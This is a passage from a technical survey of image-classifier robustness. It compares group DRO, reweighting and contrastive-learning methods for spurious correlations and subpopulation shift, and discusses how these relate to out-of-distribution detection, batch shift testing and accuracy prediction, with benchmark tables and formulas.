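On CelebA, group DRO with the usual training settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. The network fitted almost every training image, so each group's loss was close to zero and reweighting the groups had little effect. Sagawa and colleagues added a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from memorising the images. This raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

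A further adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. This compensates for the fact that models tend to do worse on new images from small groups than on the training images from those groups. In Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

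The next table compares tuned versions of three methods. "Equal sampling" draws equally often from every group.

| Training | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% |
| Equal sampling | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

Equal sampling achieved almost 90% of group DRO's gain on both datasets, but it is less dependable. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and equal sampling does not adjust for that.

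Equal group sizes may not be the best target. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated adjusted accuracy, the plain average of the group accuracies, for thousands of training mixes in a simplified model with four groups. Balanced data reached 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some far from balanced. Someone collecting more data may therefore get most of the benefit without making every group the same size.

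### Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. For CelebA, that means a gender label for each of more than 160,000 photographs, and someone has to realise beforehand that gender matters.

Other methods try to infer the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a trained network's responses to small perturbations to guess which images follow the spurious pattern, then rebalances the training data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the rebalancing used the true groups.

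Many methods described as working without group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *ProME* (2026), for example, uses them in the validation set but not in training. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model with the highest accuracy on its worst class is a fairly good substitute. On six datasets, this gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below that of the best available choice, compared with 15 points below when choosing by overall accuracy.

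### What worked across twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, medical notes and chest X-rays. In their main comparison, they used no group labels for training or for choosing settings. For methods that need groups, such as group DRO, they treated each class as one group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Living-17 | Average of all 12 |
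| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 41.7% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Group DRO (by class) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 75.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. Deep feature reweighting, which had the highest average, trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data. The next two best methods also retrain the last layer separately.

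To find out why this works, Yang and colleagues balanced the training data for either the embedding or the last layer. The table shows the average percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
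| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, the ordinary embedding apparently contains most of the information needed, but the last layer uses it badly. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, also got strong results by retraining only the last layer, using a small set of group-labelled examples. For attribute imbalance, as in the otterhound example, the embedding seems to need improvement, and balancing gained only about a point. No method in this comparison helped with missing attributes.

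The best method also depends on the dataset. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like the problem at hand.

### Contrastive pairs that cross the groups

SupCon on its own gives little protection against a spurious correlation. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as the 62.6% of ordinary training. On CelebA its accuracy was better than that of ordinary training, at 61.5% against 47.7%, but still poor. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so a network can separate the two classes largely by background. *FairContrast* (2025) warns that a contrastive loss can similarly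 separate people by a sensitive attribute in tables of personal data.

Correct-N-Contrast changes which pairs the loss uses:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier, which tends to rely on the background, and records the label it predicts for each training image.
2. For each anchor, it chooses positives from the same class for which this classifier predicted a different label.
3. It chooses negatives from other classes for which the classifier predicted the same label as for the anchor.
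4. It trains a new network on these pairs with SupCon and cross-entropy together.

If the anchor is a waterbird on water, its positives are mostly waterbirds on land, and its negatives are mostly landbirds on water. The background differs within most positive pairs and matches within most negative pairs, so the network has to rely on the bird.

Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, close to group DRO with full group labels, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.8% with SupCon to 90.9%. Much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy came from the new positives. With those positives and negatives from any other class, it was already 82.2% on Waterbirds and 79.2% on CelebA.

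Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. For any class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most

B · C₁ · (alignment loss) + C₂ · √(8 log(G/δ) / n)

The alignment loss is the average distance between embeddings from the two groups of the class that lie farthest apart. G is the number of groups in the class, n is the size of the smallest group, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. B and C₁ limit how much the output can change when the embedding changes, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.73 · C₂, so even perfect alignment would guarantee little for a group this small. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

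### Spreading a class out to find its groups

*Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) aims to prevent class collapse, whereas Correct-N-Contrast draws the groups within a class together. Chen, Fu and colleagues train with L_spread, whose second term pushes images of the same class apart, but they point out that spread alone does not keep the groups within a class separate. If the encoder is flexible enough, an otterhound and a labrador can swap places in the embedding without changing the loss, so the dogs could be well spread out with the breeds completely mixed.

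The Thanos method therefore adds an autoencoder, a network that must keep visual detail because it compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Random cropping and other such changes to the images also help keep similar images together. Without these changes, the accuracy of predicting subclasses from the embedding fell by 35.4 points.

To improve worst-group accuracy, Chen and colleagues clustered the embeddings and ran group DRO with the clusters as groups. They used the spread-out embedding to find the groups, which explains how this method and Correct-N-Contrast can both work. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% with clusters from SupCon embeddings and 89.4% with clusters from Thanos. On Waterbirds, the difference was much smaller, with 86.8% for SupCon and 88.6% for Thanos.

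Better clusters alone don't easily explain the CelebA gain. On a scale where 100 means perfect recovery of the true groups, Thanos scored 24.8 and SupCon 19.4. Yet Thanos did slightly better than even group DRO with the true group labels, which reached 88.9%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the groups better does not always improve accuracy on them.

### Changing the similarity or the embedding directly

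Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, keeps SupCon's pairs but measures similarity differently for positives and negatives. The cosine is replaced by

φ_κ = (1 + cos θ) / (1 + κ(1 − cos θ)) − 1

With κ = 0, this similarity is the ordinary cosine, and a larger κ lowers it at the same angle. Kutsuna uses a larger κ for positives than for negatives. At one of the settings tested, a positive at 70° from the anchor has a similarity no higher than that of a negative at 90°. Training therefore has to bring positives closer to the anchor than usual before the loss becomes small.

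Kutsuna added this loss to two versions of group DRO on CelebA, each with two learning-rate schedules. Average worst-group accuracy was 61.4% with group DRO alone, 71.1% with ordinary SupCon added, and 86.9% with the best setting of the new loss. Stochastic depth, a standard technique that randomly skips layers during training, reached 85.0%, so most of the benefit may come from preventing memorisation, which Sagawa and colleagues had already found essential.

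Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, work with group averages instead of pairs. They compute the mean embedding of each group and derive two directions from these means. The spurious direction is the average difference between backgrounds within a class, and the core direction is the average difference between classes on the same background. Under the assumptions of their analysis, the usual worst-group error is

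E = Φ(½ · s − ½ · c)

where s and c measure how strongly the classifier relies on the spurious and core directions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1 and c = 3 the error is 16%, and removing the spurious part lowers it to 7%. The training loss adds a penalty for s and a reward for c to a worst-group loss.

This method reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 90.3% and 91.4%, so the improvement is small on Waterbirds and there is none on CelebA. The method also needs group labels.

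SpurCon, from 2026, returns to choosing pairs and gives some positives more weight than others. In chest X-rays, the spurious cue is a medical device such as a tube, which often appears in images of ill patients. The loss gives the most weight to pairs of images from the same patient with the same diagnosis, only one of which shows a device. Positives from the same patient that also match on the device get half that weight, and positives from other patients get a quarter. The method needs only a few labelled examples to predict which other images contain a device. It trains only a small network on top of a frozen pretrained encoder.

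On Waterbirds, SpurCon reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 79.4% for a simple classifier that used the same kind of pretrained embedding and gave extra weight to rare groups. On the X-rays, SpurCon reached 73.0% and the reweighted classifier 71.0%, while the simple classifier without extra weights reached 35.6%. Most of the improvement on X-rays therefore came from reweighting, and the contrastive loss added little.

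### The pairs a detector would need

The table compares these choices with SimCLR, whose pairs Winkens and colleagues used to keep features that the labels do not require.

| Method | Pulls together | Pushes apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SupCon | Images of the same class | Images of different classes |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Same class, different predicted background | Different class, same predicted background |
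| SpurCon | Same class, most strongly if only the spurious cue differs | Images of different classes |
| Thanos | Same class, and two views of one image | Different classes, and images within a class |
| SimCLR | Two views of one image | All other images |

Correct-N-Contrast is meant to remove information about the spurious attribute. Zhang and colleagues estimated that its Waterbirds embeddings contained less than 1% as much information about the background as SupCon's did. On CelebA, the information about gender fell by about half.

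This training may remove features that a detector needs. Suppose most of the training dogs are brown and most of the cats are grey. Pairing brown dogs with grey dogs teaches the network to ignore coat colour, which should help it classify grey dogs and brown cats. But the detector could then no longer use a fox's red coat to recognise it as out-of-distribution. Thanos and SimCLR push images of the same class apart, which encourages the network to keep coat colour.

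## Why the literature keeps the problems apart

A pet classifier may need both to reject a fox and to recognise an otterhound as a dog, but researchers mostly study these abilities in separate papers, with separate datasets and measures of success. This division comes partly from the problems themselves and partly from a benchmarking habit that researchers could drop.

| | OOD detection | Generalisation under subpopulation shift |
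| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does this input come from the training distribution? In most benchmarks, does it belong to a known class? | Which known label is correct, whatever the mix of groups? |
| Unit judged | One input | A population |
| True labels at test time | Not on the list, for inputs from new classes | Always on the list |
| Information in training | Class labels, sometimes examples of OOD inputs | Class labels, sometimes group labels |
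| Metric | AUROC, FPR95 | Worst-group accuracy |
| Right response | Refuse the foreign input | Give the correct label |

A classifier labels inputs one at a time, whereas subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups across the whole population. The two problems also use metrics that measure different things. A classifier that labels every fox a dog can still reach 100% accuracy in every group if the test contains no foxes.

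Each task also depends on its own assumptions. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can generalise to test data that are nothing like the training data, and that one model can hardly handle every solvable shift at once. Researchers therefore must specify which shifts they mean. For subpopulation shift, they usually assume that each group looks the same in the test data as in the training data. For detection, they assume that foreign inputs look different from the training data.

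### Why one picture cannot reveal a new mix

Suppose a minority group makes up a share p of the training data and a larger share q of the inputs after deployment, and nothing else changes. A detector has to classify each input separately as coming from the training or the deployment distribution. In the best case, it has the correct group label for every input.

Within each group, pictures from the two sources follow the same distribution, so once the detector knows the group, nothing else in the picture helps. Its best rule is to give majority inputs a high score and minority inputs a low one. Now draw one input from each source:

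- The training input scores higher if it belongs to the majority and the new input to the minority, which has probability (1 − p)q.
- The training input scores lower in the reverse case, which has probability p(1 − q).
- Otherwise the scores are equal, and AUROC counts a tie as half.

This gives

AUROC = ½ + ½[(1 − p)q − p(1 − q)] = ½ + (q − p)/2

The AUROC is 0.725 if the minority rises from 5% to 50%, but only 0.525, barely better than guessing, if it rises from 5% to 10%. In the invented district, otterhounds rise from 1% to 40% of the dogs, which gives 0.695 for a detector that is given only dogs. These figures are upper limits, because a real detector has to infer the group from the picture. Neither SupCon nor a better distance score can raise the limit, which depends only on p and q, the minority's shares before and after the shift.

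A higher AUROC would be little use here anyway. If the minority group's share rises from 5% in training to 50% in deployment, a detector that identifies the group perfectly can reject the whole minority and still accept 95% of the training distribution. In deployment, it rejects half of all inputs, although every rejected input is valid and has a known label.

Suppose, as before, that the classifier gets 97% of the majority and 60% of the minority right. Of 1,000 new inputs, the detector rejects all 500 that come from the minority, including 300 that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Accuracy rises from 78.5% on all inputs to 97% on the accepted ones, but only because the system no longer serves the minority at all. Rejecting a fox loses no correct answers, since any label the classifier gave it would have been wrong.

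A single input can still be evidence that the mix of subpopulations has changed. Otterhounds are forty times as common among the district's dogs as among the training dogs, so seeing one is a fairly strong hint, but the classifier should still answer "dog".

### What a batch of pictures reveals

The same change is easy to detect in a large enough batch. In the harder case, where the minority share rises from 5% to 10%, the detector can count the minority inputs in a batch from each source. The AUROC is then the probability that the new batch contains more of them than the training batch, with ties again counting half.

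| Inputs per batch | Expected minority inputs, training / new | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 5 / 10 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 50 / 100 | above 0.999 |

In practice, nobody may know which groups to count. Statisticians use a two-sample test to judge whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. One simple version works on embeddings:

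1. Embed a batch of held-out ID inputs and a batch of new inputs.
2. Measure how much the two batches differ, for example by the distance between their mean embeddings.
3. Pool the embeddings, split them at random into two batches many times, and measure the difference each time.
4. Conclude that the distribution has changed if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods for detecting dataset shift. They altered either the inputs or the label proportions in several datasets, and varied the size of the change and the fraction of the data affected. The best approach used a pretrained classifier to reduce each input to fewer numbers, then ran a two-sample test on those numbers.

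They also tried to find the inputs most typical of a shift and to judge whether the shift was harmful. Training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones tended to help. When a minority grows from 5% to 50% of the inputs, the best such classifier is right 72.5% of the time on equal numbers of old and new inputs. That is too unreliable for decisions about single inputs. But on 1,000 held-out inputs, guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so 72.5% would leave no real doubt that the inputs had shifted.

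Shift testing is a third task, separate from detection and generalisation. It flags a whole batch, so there is no particular input to refuse. A sensible response might be to label a sample of the new data and retrain the classifier. Sometimes no response is needed, because a shift towards easier groups raises accuracy.

A batch test can also miss a shift if the embedding has lost the relevant feature. Half of the pictures in the invented district still show cats, so if the embedding contained only the class, as under full class collapse, the old and new embeddings would have the same distribution. The test could not then detect the otterhounds, however large the batch.

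### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital with a new mix of patients mainly wants to know whether its model has become less accurate. Checking this directly requires labels, so researchers have tried to predict accuracy from unlabelled inputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

One of the methods, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold on labelled validation data so that the share of inputs above it matches the model's accuracy. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. This works if the model becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes.

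For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked a set of models by predicted accuracy and by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For subpopulation shift, they tested only on the group known to be hardest, such as waterbirds on land, which is the most extreme reweighting possible.

| Test data | Average rank correlation of the ten methods | Methods above 0.7 |
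| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other corruptions | 0.75 | 9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.06 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.04 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.25 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. In CelebA, ordinary training teaches a model to associate blond hair with women, so it labels blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. The problem is then hard to detect from unlabelled data. A detector based on softmax confidence would presumably accept these photographs for the same reason.

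The test design probably explains some of the failures too. One method, confidence optimal transport, compares the predicted labels of the new data with the true labels of the validation data, and estimates lower accuracy when the difference is larger. The Waterbirds test set contains only waterbirds, while the validation set contains mostly landbirds, so a perfect model would predict "waterbird" every time and get the worst possible rating. The method's rank correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking.

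Single-class test sets are only part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues also took five methods that do not need a variety of classes and tested them on each class of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These classes have no strong spurious correlation, and the methods' average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the class. The same methods averaged 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role, which seems likely, although PACS also differs from the other datasets in that its picture style changes.

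### A breed missing from training

An otterhound is rare but present in the training data, and a fox belongs to no known class. A breed missing from the training data is the hardest case to assign to either problem, because it is new but has a known label. If the training photographs include no Dalmatians, a distance detector may well reject a photograph of one, even though its correct label, "dog", is a known class.

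The limit on detecting reweighting from single inputs does not apply here, because with p = 0 a detector that identified subgroups perfectly could flag every Dalmatian with no false alarms. It is harder to decide whether it should. Networks often do much worse on unseen subgroups, as the BREEDS tests showed, so always accepting them is risky, but rejecting them all would discard many correct answers.

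The next table uses invented accuracies to compare three rules for what a detector ought to reject. Each row describes 100 pictures.

| Pictures | Classifier correct | Reject new classes | Reject anything of a new kind | Reject wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foxes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dalmatians, absent from training | 70 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Cats in snow, absent from training | 80 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
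| Otterhounds, rare in training | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The correct number of fox rejections is the same under all three rules. For the Dalmatians it is 0, 100 or 30 depending on the rule, so the same detector could look excellent or useless.

### What should a detector reject?

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues follow the first rule, treating every input from a known class as ID, however it looks, because the classifier should be able to label it. Li, Kang and colleagues also describe new classes as the main target of detection in their review of 3D applications, and they exclude methods for generalisation. They apply the rule less consistently, since they also list inputs with changed lighting, weather or style as possibly OOD.

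This rule is useful because a benchmark can apply it to any classifier with the same list of labels. But it assumes that the classifier can handle altered pictures of known classes. When the classifier can't, a detector scores higher for accepting inputs that the classifier then mislabels.

The second rule is closer to the ordinary meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but that meaning is disputed. Taken literally, the term covers every picture from the invented district, even one of an ordinary cat, because the pictures were drawn from a distribution with different proportions. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition of OOD as any difference in distribution. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

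They instead distinguish four types of OOD data, from transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. A digitally blurred cat would seem to come from a transformed distribution, and a fox from the complement, which is whatever the training distribution does not cover. They also offer a template for stating which shifts a study covers, which would keep readers from taking a good result on house numbers as evidence about otterhounds.

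In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin and colleagues (2022) defend a version of the third rule. They study monitors, programs that watch a model in use, and argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, a task they call "out-of-model-scope detection". In their experiments, good OOD detection could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors.

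This is the most direct of the three rules for a user who only wants correct answers, but it makes benchmarks harder to share because each classifier makes different mistakes. If a better classifier gets 90 of the Dalmatians right instead of 70, the number the monitor should reject falls from 30 to 10.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues for rejecting some altered inputs even when the classifier labels them correctly. In medical images, its main concern, a mark or other artefact can hide or distort the signs of disease. This may leave too little evidence for a reliable diagnosis, in which case a correct label is a matter of luck. The paper adds that hospitals cannot realistically collect training images of every possible artefact, partly for reasons of privacy.

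The argument is strongest when ink covers the lesion. A classifier might learn to ignore ink that lies beside the lesion. The researchers had 2,358 photographs with ink, but kept them out of training to test the detectors. The danger was real for these classifiers, which lost accuracy on purple and black ink, but refusing every inked photograph would also discard their correct answers. The researchers accept that altered inputs range from harmless to useless, with no agreed boundary.

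Li and colleagues advise engineers to choose between generalisation and detection. They expect many users to prefer a model that copes with mild changes, such as noisy images, scans from another hospital, or typed digits instead of handwritten ones. For detection, they want engineers to specify whether they are looking for new classes or changes in appearance. This advice is sensible when a system faces only one kind of change, but a deployed system may meet a new class, such as foxes, and a familiar class that looks different, such as cats in snow, on the same day. It needs to respond differently to each.

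A single familiarity score is a poor basis for choosing how to respond to an OOD input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The detectors separated ordinary ID images well from altered CIFAR pictures, butterflies and handwritten digits. But the scores for the different OOD sources overlapped heavily, and accuracy fell markedly when the researchers tried to identify the source from the score. The right response might be to remove noise from the picture, discard it or retrain the classifier, and the score alone is often not enough to decide which.

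### Invariance and sensitivity

Even if researchers agreed on what to reject, a technical conflict would remain. To generalise, a network should give the same answer when something harmless changes, such as the background, but to detect novelty it should register the change. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and training procedures specifically to make predictions insensitive to harmless changes. They argue that using those predictions to signal such a change works against that design.

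In the extreme case, a picture and its altered copy have the same embedding, and no score computed from that embedding can separate them. SupCon pushes the network in this direction by pulling together the embeddings of differently recoloured views of the same dog, so the embedding may not encode a fox's red coat.

The conflict can be avoided because only the predicted label has to stay the same. The embedding can retain coat colour for a detector to use while the last layer gives it no weight. The detector can also use an earlier layer or a separate network. The conflict is unavoidable only when both tasks depend on the same representation and that representation has lost the information.

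Experiments with ink on skin photographs suggest that ordinary training stays well short of that extreme. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports the effect of mild random changes to the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. With the nearest-neighbour score, these changes raised the AUROC by 4.5 points for red ink and 7.2 points for other colours, although they might have been expected to make coloured ink harder to detect. The same changes lowered the AUROC for red ink by 7.2 points with DICE, a method that relies on the classifier's output.

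The researchers also checked whether a trade-off between generalisation and detection could explain their results. Across ink colours, the loss of classification accuracy and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score had a correlation of only 0.39. Good generalisation and good detection did not appear to be strict opposites, but the correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only four ink colours.

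### Principle and habit

Three of the differences between the tasks would remain under any benchmark. First, a change in only the proportions of subpopulations cannot be detected from a single input. Second, an input from a class absent from training has no correct label among the known classes. Third, an unfamiliar member of a known class still has a correct label, so novelty alone is not enough to decide whether to reject an input or classify it.

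Much of the remaining separation comes from how researchers build their tests. Detection benchmarks usually report one false-alarm rate for all ID images, which can hide the rejection of most otterhounds. Reporting the rate for each group would reveal the problem, and datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA already have the group labels needed. Tests of subpopulation shift contain only known classes, so they don't measure whether a model would confidently classify a fox as a dog.

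Narrow tests can also make a method look more general than it is. Yu and colleagues found that earlier work on predicting accuracy had concentrated on artificial corruptions and had rarely used subpopulation datasets. The methods turned out to work best on corruptions.

Leaving a problem out of scope is sometimes reasonable. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* omits changes in class proportions because they require different assumptions and tools. This reason is sound, since class proportions can be estimated from a batch of inputs but not from a single one. A review that covers only new classes is harder to justify if its readers have to build systems that will also encounter unfamiliar examples of known classes.

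Tamang and colleagues want models to handle both kinds of shift, and express the goal as minimising a combined risk:

R_OOD = R_cov + R_sem

R_cov is the risk under covariate shift and R_sem the risk under semantic shift. The formula gives the two equal weight. Minimising their sum does not necessarily minimise each one, so a model could lower the total by accepting a few more foxes while correctly labelling many more cats in snow. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the use. A pet-photo app could probably tolerate the extra foxes, while a diagnostic system might have to refuse many readable scans to avoid one confident misdiagnosis of a disease it was never trained to recognise.

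## Where the two problems affect each other

A system that has to reject foxes and recognise otterhounds usually uses the same network for both, so the two tasks can interfere with each other. An unbalanced training set can weaken detection, and training for detection can lower accuracy on altered pictures of known classes.

### Rare classes look unfamiliar

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. In their version of CIFAR-10, the most common class (aeroplanes) had 100 times as many training images as the rarest (trucks). The test set had the same number of images from each class, so this is the kind of subpopulation shift that *Change is Hard* calls class imbalance.

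All six detectors tested did worse with long-tailed CIFAR-10 as training data than with the balanced version. Like OpenOOD v1.5, the study treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of valid images rejected. This share rose from 14.6% to 34.8% for outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, and from 52.5% to 66.1% for softmax confidence. Making CIFAR-10 long-tailed means discarding images from most of its classes, so the smaller training set may explain part of the decline.

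Wang and colleagues attribute the detection errors to the rare classes. In a plot of embeddings from the outlier-exposure network, horses and ships (both rare in training) overlapped heavily with OOD images, while aeroplanes, cars and birds were separate from them. They don't give a rejection rate for each class, which would have been a more direct test. None of the three standard remedies for class imbalance that they added raised the AUROC on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

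Their own method adds a contrastive loss to outlier exposure. The formula is the same as SupCon's, but different images enter it:

- It is partial, because only the rarer half of the classes and the outliers take part. The common classes are already easy to tell from outliers.
- It is asymmetric, because outliers serve as negatives but never as anchors. Training pushes horses away from the outliers without pulling the outliers together, since they have no class in common.

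The second stage copies the last layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, and retrains the copies on the known classes alone. Each new image then passes through the network twice, once with the original layers for detection and once with the copies to predict its label.

| Long-tailed training data | FPR95: outlier exposure / new method | Accuracy: outlier exposure / new method |
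| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.7% / 33.4% | 73.8% / 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% / 67.4% | 39.0% / 43.1% |
| ImageNet | 88.2% / 87.5% | 37.6% / 45.5% |

The method recovered little of the detection performance lost to imbalance. On CIFAR-10, imbalance had raised FPR95 by about 20 points, and the method lowered it by only 1.3. Accuracy improved more, especially on the rare ImageNet classes, where it rose from 20.9% to 36.3%. Slightly more than half of the overall gain on ImageNet came from retraining the copied layers.

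Plain SupCon helped even less. With house numbers as the OOD images, adding plain SupCon to outlier exposure lowered FPR95 from 16.2% to 15.1%. Neither of the two changes lowered it further by itself. Together they lowered it to 12.2%, though the standard deviation between runs was 3.3 points.

This experiment concerns rare classes, whereas otterhounds are a rare subgroup of a common class. The method depends on identifying the rare images, which is easy when they have their own class label. The otterhounds are labelled "dog", so the method would treat them like any other dog.

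### A familiar background can hide a new class

A network that recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them might accept a picture of a boat as in-distribution. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this by varying how often the background matched the bird in Waterbirds. At 50%, the background carries no information about the label. They then ran the detector on landscapes without birds, which they call spurious OOD, and on three ordinary OOD sets of house numbers and scenes.

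Their main score was the energy, computed from the logits:

E(x) = −log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy is low when at least one logit is high, and the detector rejects inputs whose energy is too high. The table shows the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts at the usual threshold, averaged over four training runs.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Landscapes without birds | Ordinary OOD images |
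| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Detection of ordinary OOD images got steadily worse as the correlation between background and label grew. The pattern for landscapes is less certain, because the results had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points between runs. The correlation can't fully explain why the detector accepted landscapes, since it accepted 60% of them even when background and label were uncorrelated. Every training picture had a land or water background, so the landscapes would partly resemble the training data in any case.

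The result was clearer in an experiment with coloured digits, where the classifier had to tell 0 from 1 and the OOD images were other digits on the same coloured backgrounds. The detector wrongly accepted 5.4% of them when colour was unrelated to the digit, and 30.5% when the correlation was strongest. On CelebA, where the classifier recognised grey hair and the OOD images showed bald men, strengthening the correlation from about 70% to 80% made almost no difference.

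Ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 96.9% to 94.7% as the correlation grew, which was little indication of the problem. The problem was clearer on landscapes, where the classifier labelled 94% of the water ones as waterbirds and 81% of the land ones as landbirds.

Distance scores greatly reduced errors on ordinary OOD images but helped little when the background was familiar. With 70% matching backgrounds, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 47.5% of ordinary OOD images, while the Mahalanobis score accepted 0.8%. For landscapes, softmax confidence accepted 74.7% and the Mahalanobis score accepted 69.4%. On the images of bald men, the Mahalanobis score did worse than the energy score. A detector can therefore reject nearly all images of house numbers and still miss most new objects that appear against a familiar background.

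Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier which relies on the background can be arbitrarily confident about a picture with no bird in it. If the two classes are equally common, its confidence in one of them is

σ(2βs) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βs))

where s is the strength of the background cue in the picture and β is the weight that the classifier gives it. With β = 1 and s = 1.5, the confidence is 95%. This is a result about confidence, so it leaves open whether a distance score could notice that the bird is missing.

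Methods for subpopulation shift discourage the use of the background, but a network can learn to ignore the background when choosing between two birds without learning to detect that an image contains no bird. Group DRO, one such method, only slightly lowered the share of landscapes accepted, from 74.2% to 70.8%, and the share of bald men accepted, from 71.3% to 68.8%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Five other training objectives, including ordinary training, did no better than group DRO.

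None of these networks was trained with a supervised contrastive loss. Correct-N-Contrast might make birdless landscapes easier to reject because it removes background information from the embedding itself, but it may also remove features that a detector needs.

### Altered pictures of known classes

In full-spectrum tests, a detector must accept the cat in snow and reject the fox. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet for OpenOOD v1.5 and found this a significant challenge for all current approaches. No single method was best on every dataset. Training on artificially altered pictures helped in both the standard and full-spectrum settings.

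The ImageNet-OOD study by Yang and colleagues suggests why the task is so hard. Every detector they tested reacted to corrupted pictures and drawings of known classes. The corrupted pictures tended to score as less familiar than pictures of new classes. When that happens, no threshold can reject most pictures of new classes without rejecting even more of the corrupted ones. Some of those rejections would be useful, since the classifier mislabels many corrupted pictures.

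### SCONE: learning from unlabelled deployment data

SCONE, the method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to solve both parts of this task with unlabelled pictures collected where the system is in use. They call these wild data and describe them as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_covariate + π_s · P_semantic

In the main experiments, the mixture was 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise (π_c = 0.5), and 10% OOD images (π_s = 0.1). It had no labels showing which of these groups each image came from.

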